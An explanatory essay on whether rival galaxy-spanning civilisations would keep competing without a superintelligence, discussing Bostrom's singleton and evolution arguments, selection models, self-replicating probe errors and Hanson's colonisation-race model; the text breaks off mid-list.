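# Would competition between intergalactic civilisations persist without a superintelligence?

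## The question and what it assumes

Suppose one civilisation fills the Milky Way and another fills Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. Each uses the energy of every star in its galaxy, which makes it a Kardashev III civilisation, the third rank in the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's classification of civilisations by energy use. Neither has authority over the other, and there are unclaimed galaxies beyond both. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers who write about the very long term have asked whether two such neighbours would go on competing, and what could stop them. Some hold that competition would continue, and would slowly reshape the competitors, unless a single power controlled them all. They often say that a superintelligence is most likely to be that power or to create it. Whether competition would persist without a superintelligence is a separate question, and the answer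 depends on what else could stop it.

Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, lists three things that could in principle stop competitive pressure. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage. Several powers could bind one another by agreement. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that each power can ignore its neighbours. Assadi was writing about Earth and set aside the case of separate planets to keep the paper manageable, but a footnote credits Lukas Finnveden with the point that the problem recurs whenever civilisations from different planets meet. A superintelligence might help with any of the three remedies, though none of them requires one by definition.

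### Singletons and superintelligences

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a "singleton" as a world order with only one independent decision-making power at its highest level. This power can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

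Many arrangements count as a singleton. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine too strong for anyone else to threaten. An earlier paper, *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004), adds a stable alliance of leading powers. Even a moral code that tells its followers to favour other followers can qualify. Once enough agents keep the code and can check on one another, the rest do better by joining, so the code spreads until everyone keeps it, with nobody in charge. A singleton could also contain a huge variety of agents who pursue their own ends, as a liberal state does.

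If a stable alliance and a self-enforcing code both count as singletons, then almost any durable agreement that ends competition will count as one, and "competition persists without a singleton" is nearly true by definition. The claim keeps some content only because peace might come about without a singleton. Defence might take so few resources that nobody attacks, or civilisations might be too far apart to attack each other.

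Reach matters as well. A government of all Earth is no singleton, on Bostrom's account, if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lie within reach, whereas many singletons could coexist in the universe if they were too far apart ever to affect one another. Andromeda is close enough to affect the Milky Way. So a government that ruled every star in the Milky Way, with an independent Andromeda next door, would be one of two powers and nothing more. (Cosmic expansion will eventually carry most other galaxies out of reach, which could turn a mere power into a singleton without its doing anything.)

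A superintelligence is an artificial mind that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field of thought, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. This definition is adapted from Bostrom (1998), *How Long Before Superintelligence?* Bostrom left open whether such a mind would be conscious and whether it would be built from one computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and are much worse than a single person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation. By the same reasoning, an alliance of a billion worlds would not be a superintelligence, however much it achieved.

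One of these terms describes how power is distributed and the other describes how able a mind is, so they can combine in four ways.

| | No superintelligence | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Several independent powers** | Rival civilisations whose most capable minds are roughly human | Rival civilisations, each with a superintelligence of its own |
| **A singleton** | A republic, dictatorship, alliance or shared code that covers every power within reach | One machine that no one else can threaten, or a government that relies on such a machine |

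"Without a superintelligence" covers the whole left-hand column. The claim that only a singleton could end the competition is about the rows, and it does not imply that the columns matter. In an example that belongs in the upper right-hand cell, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) imagines a war between the Milky Way and Andromeda in which mature AI runs both galaxies, both sides have finished inventing things, and their resources match to within about a factor of ten. Both sides presumably have superintelligence, yet war is still possible. Millidge thinks it would seldom pay, but his reasons come from physics and do not depend on who is in charge.

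Some cases are hard to classify. If a superintelligence invents the lie detector that an alliance relies on, and humans then run the alliance, it still counts as a case with a superintelligence, because the alliance could not have formed without one.

The left-hand column also needs more explanation than it usually gets. A civilisation that can harness a galaxy could presumably build a superintelligence, unless superintelligence is impossible. If it is possible, several independent powers can stay in the upper left-hand cell only if each declines to build one for millions of years, while suspecting that the others might. Perhaps none of them would want one. Otherwise, their restraint would require remarkable coordination, and powers capable of that would already be partway to a singleton.

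### A race, a war and a process of selection

"Competition" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that two civilisations race for resources nobody yet owns, that they fight over resources somebody already owns, or that selection operates on them. Under selection, inherited traits affect how fast their bearers multiply or gain resources, which changes the make-up of the whole population. Any of these can stop while the others continue.

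In the race that the economist Robin Hanson (2008) describes, colonists spread out from Earth in a wave, "hindered only by nature and each other". A colonist can lose without any fighting, simply by arriving second. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast and builds on Millidge's analysis, expects conquest not to be worthwhile but still expects a "cosmic land grab", in which whoever settles a galaxy first probably keeps it. On that view, nearly everything depends on the race rather than on war. Wiblin estimates that the land grab would last a few million years, which is only long enough to reach the nearest galaxies, since light takes about 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda. A race for everything within reach would last billions of years.

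War could also continue after all resources have been claimed and the race for them is over. Millidge points to a long period after colonisation has finished, but before cosmic expansion has separated the galaxies, when civilisations could still attack each other.

Selection can occur without theft or violence. Bostrom distinguishes two ways one kind of agent can outcompete another. In one, the losers run out of resources and die out. In the other, they survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but make up an ever smaller fraction of the total. He worries that rivals could outcompete what he calls eudaemonic agents, who keep consciousness and activities worth having for their own sake. Suppose eudaemonic agents hold 100 galaxies and never lose one, while rivals who care only about expansion go from 100 galaxies to 900. The eudaemonic share falls from a half to a tenth. Bostrom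 counts this as a disaster because of what the eudaemonic agents could have done with the 800 galaxies their rivals gained. Someone who cares only that worthwhile lives continue somewhere could reasonably be less upset.

Rivalry can also continue without selection. If an accident of timing decides who gets which galaxy, there are winners and losers, but no trait spreads because of its effects. The same is true if the rivals do not differ in any trait that matters. Bostrom thinks error-correcting codes could prevent almost all random mutation during copying. But they would not remove differences in the founding population, and he doubts that anyone could foresee all the effects of learning and self-enhancement. This is one reason he argues that only a singleton could control evolution.

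Even a general war might not select against the agents Bostrom wants to protect. He expects shifting alliances, with eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents on every side. Some of the eudaemonic ones could bargain their way into the winning coalition, and if its members were able to commit themselves permanently, those agents would be safe from then on. (The surviving coalition would then be a singleton of a kind, reached by an expensive route.)

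It also matters whether anyone chose the competition. Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean a future in which competition drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Firms competing in a deliberately created market do not bring about such a future, and two galaxies racing under rules they had both accepted might not either. So evidence that competition would persist does not establish that it would decide what the future is like.

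### Two and a half million light years

No signal travels faster than light, which severely constrains all of this. Li, Riess and Yuan (2021), in *A sub-2% Distance to M31*, measured the distance to Andromeda (M31 in the catalogues) using 55 Cepheids, stars whose true luminosity can be worked out from how long they take to brighten and dim. They got 761 kiloparsecs, give or take 11, which is 2.48 million light years with an uncertainty of about 36,000.

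A question sent to Andromeda and answered at once would therefore bring its reply after about 5 million years, which is longer than the genus *Homo* has existed. Anyone checking whether Andromeda is keeping a promise sees what it was doing 2.5 million years ago, and anyone firing a beam at it has to aim with information that will be 5 million years old when the beam lands. A physical craft that covers $d$ light years at a fraction $\beta$ of the speed of light arrives $d(1/\beta - 1)$ years after the light from its launch. At 90% of light speed, that gives Andromeda up to 276,000 years of warning, and at 99% about 25,000, if someone there notices the launch.

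Messages also take a long time to cross a single galaxy. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, based on NASA's estimate that Andromeda is roughly 25 Milky Way diameters away, so a message from rim to rim takes about 100,000 years. Speaking of "two civilisations", each acting as one, therefore assumes that someone has already solved the problem of governing a galaxy despite such delays.

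Bostrom has a proposal for this, in a footnote to the 2004 paper. A singleton could give all its colonisers a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, and one of those laws would require them to pass the desire on. As technology improved, so would the checks on each new generation, and the probability of defection would approach zero. As stated, the condition is a little too weak. Let $p_n$ be the chance that someone in generation $n$ defects, and treat the generations as independent. The chance that nobody ever defects is

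$$\prod_{n=1}^{\infty}(1-p_n),$$

which stays above zero only if the $p_n$ add up to a finite sum. If $p_n = 1/(n+1)$, the risk approaches zero and yet somebody defects eventually, with certainty. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with each generation, the singleton holds for ever with a probability of about 98%. And since later generations have more members, the checks on each coloniser have to improve faster still. None of this rules the proposal out, but it does show how demanding it is. *Biting Evolution Bullets*, a post on Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias*, gives the pessimistic view: once enough colonists of varied personality are moving away fast enough, threats and rewards from the centre can no longer coordinate what happens at the frontier, the moving edge of the region they are colonising.

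### Why the evidence is indirect

Humanity is the only known civilisation, and it has not yet settled another planet. All the evidence on this question is therefore indirect, and each kind has its own weakness.

It is well established in evolutionary theory what happens when traits vary, pass to descendants and affect reproduction, but not whether a civilisation that copies itself with error-correcting codes would meet those conditions. Economic models of colonisation get definite results from assumptions that nobody can check. Hanson, for instance, assumes that after a million years of searching, technology hardly improves any more and is almost equally available to everyone. Expansions on Earth provide evidence from real cases, but the rivals were members of one species and could exchange letters within a year or two. The theory of cooperation mostly concerns players who find out what the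 other side did in time to respond.

Physics sets the firmest limits on war, if the known laws are correct. Millidge rules out wormholes and faster-than-light travel at the start, and warns that he is not a physicist.

Astronomy bears mainly on whether rivals exist. Wiblin argues that a hostile Kardashev III civilisation nearby could have vaporised Earth at any time, so Earth's survival is good evidence that there isn't one. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because if Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. Bostrom raises the same objection to taking comfort from life's long record of success on Earth. Finding no signs of other civilisations in the sky would be better evidence, but we would learn little from it about how rivals would behave if they met.

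People who know this material also disagree about what it suggests. Bostrom sees a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies, and thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Brian Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, sees cooperation growing in multicellular organisms and human societies but Darwinian competition recurring in both, and he leaves the question open.

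## The evolutionary argument that rivalry persists

One reason to expect competition to continue is that evolution looks impossible to stop. The technologist Perry Metzger compared eliminating it to eliminating gravitation, since there will be selection pressure "so long as there are limited resources and multiple competing actors" able to pass on their characteristics. Two galactic civilisations with unclaimed galaxies around them seem to fit that description. One of them could not end the competition by ceasing to expand, because its rivals would then hold a growing share of resources, and the average civilisation would be more inclined to expand than before.

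Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, quotes Metzger in order to disagree. Limited resources and competing replicators do not guarantee any noticeable evolution, in his view, and one has to ask how much selection pressure there is. That objection is best tested on a more careful version of the argument, which Bostrom supplies in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He was writing about humanity's descendants rather than alien galaxies, and he claimed only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that evolution will turn out well. In outline:

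1. In a technologically advanced society, the traits that multiply fastest may not be the ones that make life worth living.
2. If so, agents with the faster-growing traits will displace the others, or at least hold an ever larger share of resources.
3. Nobody can reliably prevent such agents from appearing.
4. A government can change which traits pay, through taxes, subsidies and bans, but this costs it some of its output.
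5. Rivals that do not bear the cost will outgrow it.
6. So only a government without rivals, a singleton, can control evolution for good.

### Traits that might not pay

Bostrom supports the first step with two stories about uploads, which are human minds run as software by scanning a brain in enough detail to emulate it. In the first, "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads can split off parts of their minds and trade them. An upload that needs arithmetic only for its accounts rents an arithmetic module when they are due. Later it rents a language module, and eventually an executive module that scans its goals and runs its affairs. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking are like people who grow their own vegetables. They may enjoy it, but they are less efficient and are outcompeted. The economy ends up full of structures that are more intricate than anything alive today but are not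 conscious.

In the second story, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers stay conscious but lose humour, love, games and art, because fitness now comes from constant drudgery aimed at "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Both stories are only possibilities. Modules might work together only if they are tailored to one another, in which case whole minds of about human size would remain the most efficient. But human-like minds may be the best design only under the constraints of neurons, and software would face different constraints.

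Today's comfortable conditions are weak evidence against the evolutionary argument, because human desires have not adapted to modern life. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does. Incomes have risen above subsistence because economies have grown faster than populations, and populations grow slowly partly because human reproduction is slow. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly and double their numbers in days. Bostrom notes that settling space would not relieve the pressure on resources for long, because even colonisation at the speed of light adds resources only as a power of time, while an unchecked population of uploads would grow exponentially.

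Bostrom doubts that natural selection would continue to preserve play and display, although both have survived it so far. Poetry may serve a similar purpose to a peacock's tail, which signals fitness because only a fit bird can bear the burden of one. But he argues that much display in nature serves sexual selection, which is unnecessary for minds that reproduce by copying, and that an auditor who can inspect a mind directly does not need a poem. Signals that use up resources can also be worthless in themselves. He mentions the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in which chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

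All this makes the first premise possible, and he claims no more than that. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith returned to the question in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), where he tries to isolate the ways good values might carry an inherent disadvantage. For rival galaxies, the relevant disadvantage would be slower expansion, and it isn't obvious that valuing music would slow a civilisation's expansion. A civilisation could also postpone music until the competition was over. Bostrom expects eudaemonic powers that foresee defeat to cut back on such activities early, and he counts this as a loss. The loss is much smaller if they can trust their successors to resume those activities.

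### How selection moves up a level

If the worry is justified and a government wants to protect its eudaemonic citizens, Bostrom prefers taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds, so that people outsource only where the returns are greatest. A ban would sacrifice more efficiency, because outsourcing is assumed to be the most efficient way to do many tasks. He does not trust the market to protect eudaemonic minds without intervention. The more productive agents might rob the others or capture the legislature, values might drift in one direction over the generations, and the survival of worthwhile lives is a public good, so each person has an incentive to let others fund it.

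But a power that follows this policy devotes part of its output to consciousness or leisure, so it grows more slowly than one that devotes everything to growth. The power itself then becomes the less fit variant. This is what Bostrom means when he argues that selection would re-emerge at a higher level.

An equation due to the geneticist George Price makes the point exact. In the simple form that Yudkowsky uses, the change in the average value of a trait equals the covariance between that trait and relative fitness. A standard extension splits the change into two parts. Let $W_k$ be the factor by which power $k$ grows in one period, and $Z_k$ the share of its resources that eudaemonic agents hold. Weighting each power by its starting size, the overall eudaemonic share changes by

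$$\Delta\bar Z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(W_k,Z_k)}{\bar W}+\frac{\operatorname{E}(W_k\,\Delta Z_k)}{\bar W}.$$

A well-designed tax can hold the second term, change within powers, at zero. But no domestic policy removes the first term, selection between powers, as long as powers with more eudaemonic agents grow more slowly.

Suppose two powers are equal in size. Eudaemonic agents hold 90% of one and 10% of the other, and both governments keep those shares fixed. The first power grows by 50% while the second doubles. The covariance between eudaemonic share and growth factor is −0.1 and the average growth factor is 1.75, so the eudaemonic share of the whole falls from 50% to about 44%. This happens even though neither government has lost control at home and nobody has stolen anything. Eudaemonic agents still end up with 55% more resources than they started with, so they are nowhere near extinction.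 If this process repeats often enough, they eventually become marginal, as Bostrom claims, but extinction would require something more, such as conquest.

If there is only one power, the first term is zero, because a single item cannot covary with anything. That is the whole formal case for a singleton. (It is no recommendation: Bostrom warns that a singleton might also make an oppressive regime permanent.)

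His own exception is a war of shifting alliances, in which some eudaemonic agents join the winning coalition and are safe from then on. Advanced agents, unlike plants, can bargain, and they might be able to bind themselves to an ally permanently, using mind-scanning to prove their commitment and motivation-control technology to maintain it. The less efficient type might therefore survive such a struggle, although ecology would suggest that it dies out. This outcome assumes that nobody uses a doomsday weapon, and the victorious alliance would still have to prevent its own members from evolving in ways that led them to overthrow it.

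The exception lets a less efficient type survive without a singleton to protect it from the start. But the exception looks fragile between galaxies. A scan of the minds that govern Andromeda would be 2.5 million years out of date when it reached the Milky Way, so the commitment would have to bind those minds' successors as well.

### Variation and inheritance

For the evolutionary argument to apply to civilisations, they must differ in some trait, pass it on, grow at different rates because of it, and do so for enough generations that the changes add up. Yudkowsky gives corporations as an example of competitors that don't meet these conditions, even though they compete for limited resources, go bankrupt and occasionally produce spin-offs. A spin-off may have little in common with its parent, since a chief executive cannot be copied. If corporations bear little resemblance to their ancestors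 four generations back, selection can accumulate over only about four generations. DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million bases in each generation, which lets natural selection accumulate enough changes to build an eye.

Bostrom's argument needs only a limited kind of evolution. *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2018) distinguishes this kind, for which variation, heredity and selection are enough, from an open-ended kind that keeps producing novelty, for which they are not. A comment under Yudkowsky's post applies much the same distinction to machines. Its example is self-replicating nanobots with a circuit that eventually shuts replication off. If one of them loses the circuit, its descendants can multiply without limit, so a single step of selection has dramatic results without adding complexity. Similarly, a type of coloniser that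 was very rare at first could come to dominate the frontier without improving at all.

Intergalactic colonisers would probably be self-replicating probes, which land, build copies of themselves from local materials and send the copies on. In 1983 the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman worried that such probes might mutate and destroy their makers, or convert the whole galaxy into probes. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) points out that the physicist Frank Tipler had already replied to this in the paper they were criticising. He argued that engineers, unlike biological evolution, have foresight and can build in restrictions on faulty reproduction. Computer memory is some evidence that he was right, since the world's computers constantly copy data with negligible uncorrected errors.

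Yudkowsky describes a stronger safeguard from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. It proposes encrypting the replication instructions so that changing one bit scrambles the entire decrypted output. A mutation would then produce rubbish instead of a slightly different and possibly better device, so selection would have no small improvements to accumulate. Bostrom accepts this and calls such replicators evolution-proof.

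Errors outside the instructions are harder to exclude. A robot arm might fail to attach one carbon atom, and the missing atom might cause the same defect in the arm it builds. Yudkowsky calls these errors prions, after the misfolded proteins that spread their own shape, and thinks they would rarely matter. Suppose a device copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and a lucky prion cuts this to 999.99999 seconds. The improved type would need about two billion doublings to rise from one in a million to half the population. The visible universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms, so even devices of one atom each would run out of material after about 266 doublings.

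Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, takes hardware errors in self-replicating (von Neumann) probes more seriously. Machines cut, weld and weigh with finite accuracy, and a machine with a slight defect builds a slightly worse successor. In his toy model each generation loses 5% of its function, so generation $n$ works at $0.95^n$ of the original standard, and replication fails once this falls to 10%. The probes take 29,000 years to cover the first 100 light years and another 114,000 to cover the next 100. The expansion stops after 45 generations, some 225 light years from home, even though the software never changes.

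Kowald concedes that engineers could avoid the breakdown by building more accurately, as living cells do, but he expects them not to bother, because accuracy takes time and makers who live for a few thousand years at most have little interest in what a probe does at the far side of the galaxy. That seems a poor description of a civilisation trying to reach other galaxies. Selection would also occur in the model if designs varied. Probes that lose only 1% of their function per generation would last for 229 generations and reach about 1,145 light years, so every probe found beyond 225 light years would come from the more careful makers.

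*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes combining error-correcting codes with a cap on the number of generations, like the limit on how often human cells divide, and suggests that this would also prevent the breakdown Kowald describes. But his errors occur in the machinery, and the codes protect only the blueprint. Any lineage that escaped the cap would also have a huge advantage over those still subject to it. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) models probes that mutate into predators of other probes, and predicts that mutation would keep producing new predators. Probes could destroy themselves when they detect an error, but the same safeguard in cells sometimes fails and leads to cancer.

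Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post objects that encryption is a competitive handicap, because the device must keep decrypting its instructions and cannot adapt to threats. This is similar to Bostrom's fifth premise, with safety instead of happiness as the trait that brings a competitive disadvantage. The handicap could be serious for bacteria-sized machines that copy themselves every few minutes, but a probe that takes centuries to build its successor can presumably check the plans with little relative delay.

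Copying errors are probably controllable, and Bostrom's argument never relied on them. Minds that share modules can combine them in unforeseen ways, and people who enhance their abilities may come to want different things. People may also change as they grow up or encounter a persuasive idea. A society would have to ban experiment and reform to prevent all these changes, and Bostrom considers such a static world undesirable in itself. He suggests safety pacts, under which an upload would authorise a trusted copy to reverse any change to its mind that the original would have rejected. These pacts would slow changes in values, but the copies would have to remain trustworthy for millions of years unless machines could permanently enforce the founders' values.

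The founding population may also already contain the variation that selection needs. Some people alive today would copy themselves as often as they could and give up all leisure to do it. If they are among the first colonists, selection can favour them without any new mutations. Error correction, which some people hoped would stop evolution, prevents new variants from arising, but it also makes inheritance nearly perfect, so any differences among the founders persist for selection to act on. If ten founding cultures were copied without error, selection would have almost ideal conditions until one had displaced the other nine, and would then stop because no variation remained.

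### Counting the generations

How far selection would get depends mostly on how many times it can act. Let one type grow faster than another by a fraction $s$ per generation. The ratio of their numbers is then multiplied by $1+s$ each time, and a type that starts with a small share $p_0$ reaches half the population after

$$n=\frac{\ln\big((1-p_0)/p_0\big)}{\ln(1+s)}$$

generations. With a 1% advantage and a start at one in a million, $n$ is about 1,390. Another 460 or so take it to 99%.

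A single mutant's lineage would probably die out, because most new lineages are lost by chance while they are still rare. Yudkowsky cites the rule that a new beneficial mutation's chance of spreading is about twice its advantage, so a 1% advantage gives a 2% chance. But if the type starts with 230 copies, the chance that at least one lineage spreads is about 99%. A founding population of 230 million would include that many copies even if only one in a million members were of this type.

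Colonists who hop ten light years at a time need 10,000 hops to cross the Milky Way, which is 100,000 light years across. If each hop is a generation, the type with the 1% advantage makes up half of the frontier after about 14,000 light years. An advantage of 0.14% would be enough to reach half by the end of the crossing.

This seems to conflict with the limit of 266 doublings, which led Yudkowsky to think that replicators would exhaust their resources after a few generations. He adds that selection usually requires much of the population to die repeatedly to make room for the next generation. On a frontier, unclaimed stars provide that room. Colonists in the interior stop multiplying because they have no free stars within reach, while those at the edge continue, so thousands of generations can fit into a galaxy that would be full after a few dozen doublings if every colony could keep growing.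 However, the formula treats the frontier as one well-mixed population, whereas a colonist competes mainly with its neighbours. Experiments on spreading organisms are a better guide than algebra to how much this matters.

Spreading between galaxies can take very few hops. A civilisation that launches probes directly from its own galaxy can reach every target in one hop, or two if some launches come from a neighbouring galaxy. If the probes instead relay from galaxy to galaxy in steps of 2.5 million light years, the distance to Andromeda, travelling ten billion light years takes 4,000 hops.

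| Case | Generations | Where a type with a 1% advantage gets to from one in a million | Advantage it would need to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two direct hops between galaxies | 2 | 1.02 in a million | 1,000 times its rivals' growth |
| Kowald's probes until they fail | 45 | 1.6 in a million | 36% |
| Doublings until the atoms run out | 266 | 14 in a million | 5.3% |
| Relays over ten billion light years | 4,000 | Practically everyone | 0.35% |
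| Ten-light-year hops across the Milky Way | 10,000 | Practically everyone | 0.14% |

The first row is a problem for the claim that selection moves up a level. Suppose one government controls evolution throughout the Milky Way, which reduces its growth by 1% per generation, while its rival in Andromeda does not. If each starts with a 50% share, the Milky Way's share falls to 49.5% after two hops and would fall to a third after 70. A galaxy that expands by direct hops can therefore be eudaemonic without losing much ground, provided that it has controlled evolution at home, where selection acts over thousands of short hops. If it hasn't, selection inside the galaxy will already have determined what sort of colonist it sends out.

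A probe that flies directly to its destination might arrive sooner than a relay of probes, because it doesn't stop to build successors. Competition could therefore reduce the number of generations, if probes can survive such long journeys and aim well enough.

This conclusion is weaker if the first to arrive takes everything, because a race can then be decisive in a single generation. If two probes leave for Andromeda together, one travelling at 99% of the speed of light arrives about 26,000 years before one travelling at 98%, so a small difference in speed decides who gets the galaxy. For that to happen repeatedly, though, the rivals would have to start within a few tens of thousands of years of each other.

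Competition between intergalactic civilisations probably wouldn't persist without a superintelligence. Sebastian Hagen, one of the first readers of Bostrom's paper, argued on the SL4 mailing list that two civilisations would hardly ever become superintelligent at about the same time, so the leader's extra years of research and construction could make any inefficiency in its values irrelevant. Michael Wilson (2004), in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, quoted Hagen and agreed that the problem was competition between agents within a single civilisation, not between alien powers. The point about timing applies to civilisations of any intelligence, and a head start leads to selection only if descendants inherit whatever caused it.

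The other complication is that long journeys leave time for values to change. The values of two colonies from the same civilisation could diverge widely over 2.5 million years, even without copying errors or selection. This would create new variation and perhaps new rivals.

### Which premises carry the argument

Premises 2 and 5 are close to arithmetic. If a difference in growth persists for enough generations, the faster type becomes an ever larger share of the population, whether the competitors are bacteria or governments. Premise 3 can be much weaker than Bostrom makes it. He argues that nobody can prevent new variants from arising, but a mixed founding population would also supply the variation that selection requires. Evolution-proof copying therefore fails as a general answer, because it would work only if all the colonists started with the same values and stopped learning.

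The argument therefore depends on two empirical questions. The first is whether worthwhile lives slow expansion at all, since a rival can only exploit a difference in growth. Nobody has measured this, and agents who can wait until the race is over could make the slowdown very small. The second is how many generations of expansion there would be, which depends on how far a probe can travel without stopping. Bostrom could ignore this question because he had in mind fast-copying uploads, for which the long-run effects of selection might arrive quite soon.

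If either of these goes against the argument, selection between galaxies would be negligible, and no singleton would be needed to control it. Civilisations in different galaxies could still race each other for unclaimed galaxies.

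## Hanson's model of a colonisation race

Robin Hanson built a formal model of such a race in the late 1990s. Until then, most astronomers who asked whether aliens would fill the galaxy had relied on guesses about what aliens are like. Michael Papagiannis expected the survivors to be "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations", and Carl Sagan and William Newman assumed zero population growth. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, wanted a method that did not depend on such guesses. If colonists want different things, act on their wishes freely and keep expanding for long enough, the colonists at the frontier will be the ones whose behaviour keeps them there. One can then work out how they behave without knowing much else about them. (The "cosmic commons" are resources in space that no one yet owns or can defend.)

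### Seeds, oases and colonies

Hanson treats space as a desert with scattered "oases", such as stars. A "seed" is anything that can cross the desert and turn the raw materials of an oasis into a colony. The colony grows for a while and then launches new seeds at oases further out. In the basic model, all oases are alike and technology no longer changes.

Hanson assumed that nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis before settling it, because he could not see how anyone would police settlers who travel at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The first seed to land gets the oasis, and a seed that finds its target taken is too weak to try another.

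A colony decides how long to stay before launching ($s$), how far its seeds should fly ($x$) and how fast ($v$). It also decides how well they should withstand dust grains and cosmic rays, which Hanson calls their hardness ($h$). The number of seeds follows from its budget. Let $R(s)$ be the resources the colony has after a stay of length $s$, minus the fixed cost of a launching facility, and let $C(v,h)$ be the cost of one more seed. The colony can then launch $R/C$ seeds. Many of them will die on the way, so let $A(x,v,h)$ be the number that must set out for one to survive on average. The expected number of survivors per colony is

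$$G=\frac{R(s)}{C(v,h)\,A(x,v,h)},$$

and the time from one landing to the next is $T=s+x/v$, where $s$ includes the time a seed needs to stop. A longer stay pays for more seeds but delays all of them. Faster or tougher seeds cost more, so the colony can afford fewer.

### Why slower lineages disappear from the edge

A lineage that keeps making the same choices advances $x$ light years every $T$ years. The edge of the colonised region therefore moves at the highest average speed that any lineage can sustain:

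$$w=\max_{x,T,v,h}\ \frac{x}{T}\quad\text{subject to}\quad G\ge 1.$$

Here $w$ is the speed of the frontier. The condition $G\ge 1$ means that each colony at least replaces itself; otherwise its lineage would die out.

At the edge, $G$ ends up equal to 1, meaning that on average one of a colony's seeds founds a new colony, whether it launches ten or ten trillion. If each colony there had two surviving offspring instead, some could launch a little earlier or aim a little further and still have at least one. Their descendants would pull ahead, multiply in the empty space in front and form the new edge. This continues until no colony can launch earlier or aim further without averaging fewer than one surviving offspring.

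Some invented figures show how the choices interact. Suppose that seeds fly at half the speed of light and that half the remaining seeds die every ten light years they travel. A colony grows quickly at first, then more slowly as it uses up the best materials.

| Years at the oasis | Seeds launched | Distance that one seed survives (light years) | Years from landing to landing | Average speed (share of light speed) |
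|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | 20 | 240 | 8.3% |
| 300 | 256 | 80 | 460 | 17.4% |
| 400 | 4,096 | 120 | 640 | 18.75% |
| 600 | 16,384 | 140 | 880 | 15.9% |

The lineage that stays for 400 years wins, although others leave sooner and its seeds fly no faster than theirs. After 100,000 years it is about 1,400 light years ahead of the lineage that stays for 300. It also waits until its growth has slowed, and Hanson proves that lineages at the leading edge do this whenever seeds face a constant risk per light year. He infers that colonists with these values would not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth, which has sped up over history, began to slow.

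Suppose a colony with the winning strategy spends half its final resources on art. It launches 2,048 seeds, which must aim ten light years nearer, and its lineage averages 17.7% of light speed, only about 5% slower than if it had spent nothing on art. But after about 12,000 years, or 19 generations, the lineage is a full 120-light-year hop behind, and faster settlers will have taken the oases it wanted. If it spent a tenth on art, falling that far behind would take about 126 generations, so a small taste for luxury removes a lineage from the edge only if the race is long. Diverting resources earlier, while the colony was still growing, would set it back further, because it would lose compound growth as well.

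Hanson's own numerical example concerns hardness. With a constant risk per light year, halving the risk reduces the number of seeds needed from $A$ to its square root. A trillion plain seeds are then as effective as a million seeds that face half the risk per light year, or a thousand that face a quarter of it. So a colony that would otherwise launch a trillion seeds should be willing to spend up to a million times as many resources on each seed if this halves the rate at which seeds die.

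### Life behind the edge

Small accidents of timing make most colonists fall behind. Since most of the colonised universe will eventually lie far behind the edge, Hanson also wanted to know how these colonists behave. He assumes that they make whatever choices satisfy

$$U(r,t)=\max_{x,T,v,h}\ G\;Q(r+x,\,t+T)\;U(r+x,\,t+T).$$

$U(r,t)$ is the value to the colonists of landing a seed at distance $r$ from the origin of the expansion, at time $t$ after the expansion began. $Q$ is the probability that a seed reaching the next place will find a free oasis. The value of a landing is the expected number of seeds that survive the next journey, times $Q$, times the value of landing at the next oasis.

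At the edge, $Q$ is close to 1. Further back, some journeys are wasted because other colonists have already taken the oases. If 90% of oases are occupied, a seed that picks its target blindly has a 10% chance of finding a free one. Instruments that detect nine colonies out of ten and never mistake a free oasis for an occupied one would raise this to about 53%. Colonists therefore put more resources into looking as free oases become rarer. They also stay longer at each oasis and consider a wider range of oases, and if the hardness of their seeds is fixed, they launch more seeds at lower speeds.

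Hanson finds that colonists will wait any length of time for an investment whose returns keep up with the colonisation wave, but they discount returns that fall behind it. They therefore place no value on anything that can be developed only slowly. If launching the main fleet has reduced growth at an oasis, the colonists who remain there want to leave as soon as possible.

The title of *Burning Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1999) reflects its comparison of the colonisation wave to a wildfire, which consumes the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. The wave's fuel is whatever lets a seed grow quickly into a site that can launch more seeds. In the paper, Hanson answers a reader who could not see what colonists would use up, since they don't destroy atoms. He replies that if seeds grew faster in comets than in asteroids, the wave might leave behind systems with many asteroids and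 few comets.

### An empty sky as a burnt one

A region that the colonisation wave had crossed could look uninhabited. Hanson cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that local matter intercepts less than 1% of each star's light. This is puzzling if advanced civilisations live there and want energy, but less so if the colonists left long ago because collecting all of a star's light took too long to be worthwhile.

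The model also has consequences that astronomers could look for:

- a "wall" of fresh colonisation at some distance from Earth, perhaps a very large one;
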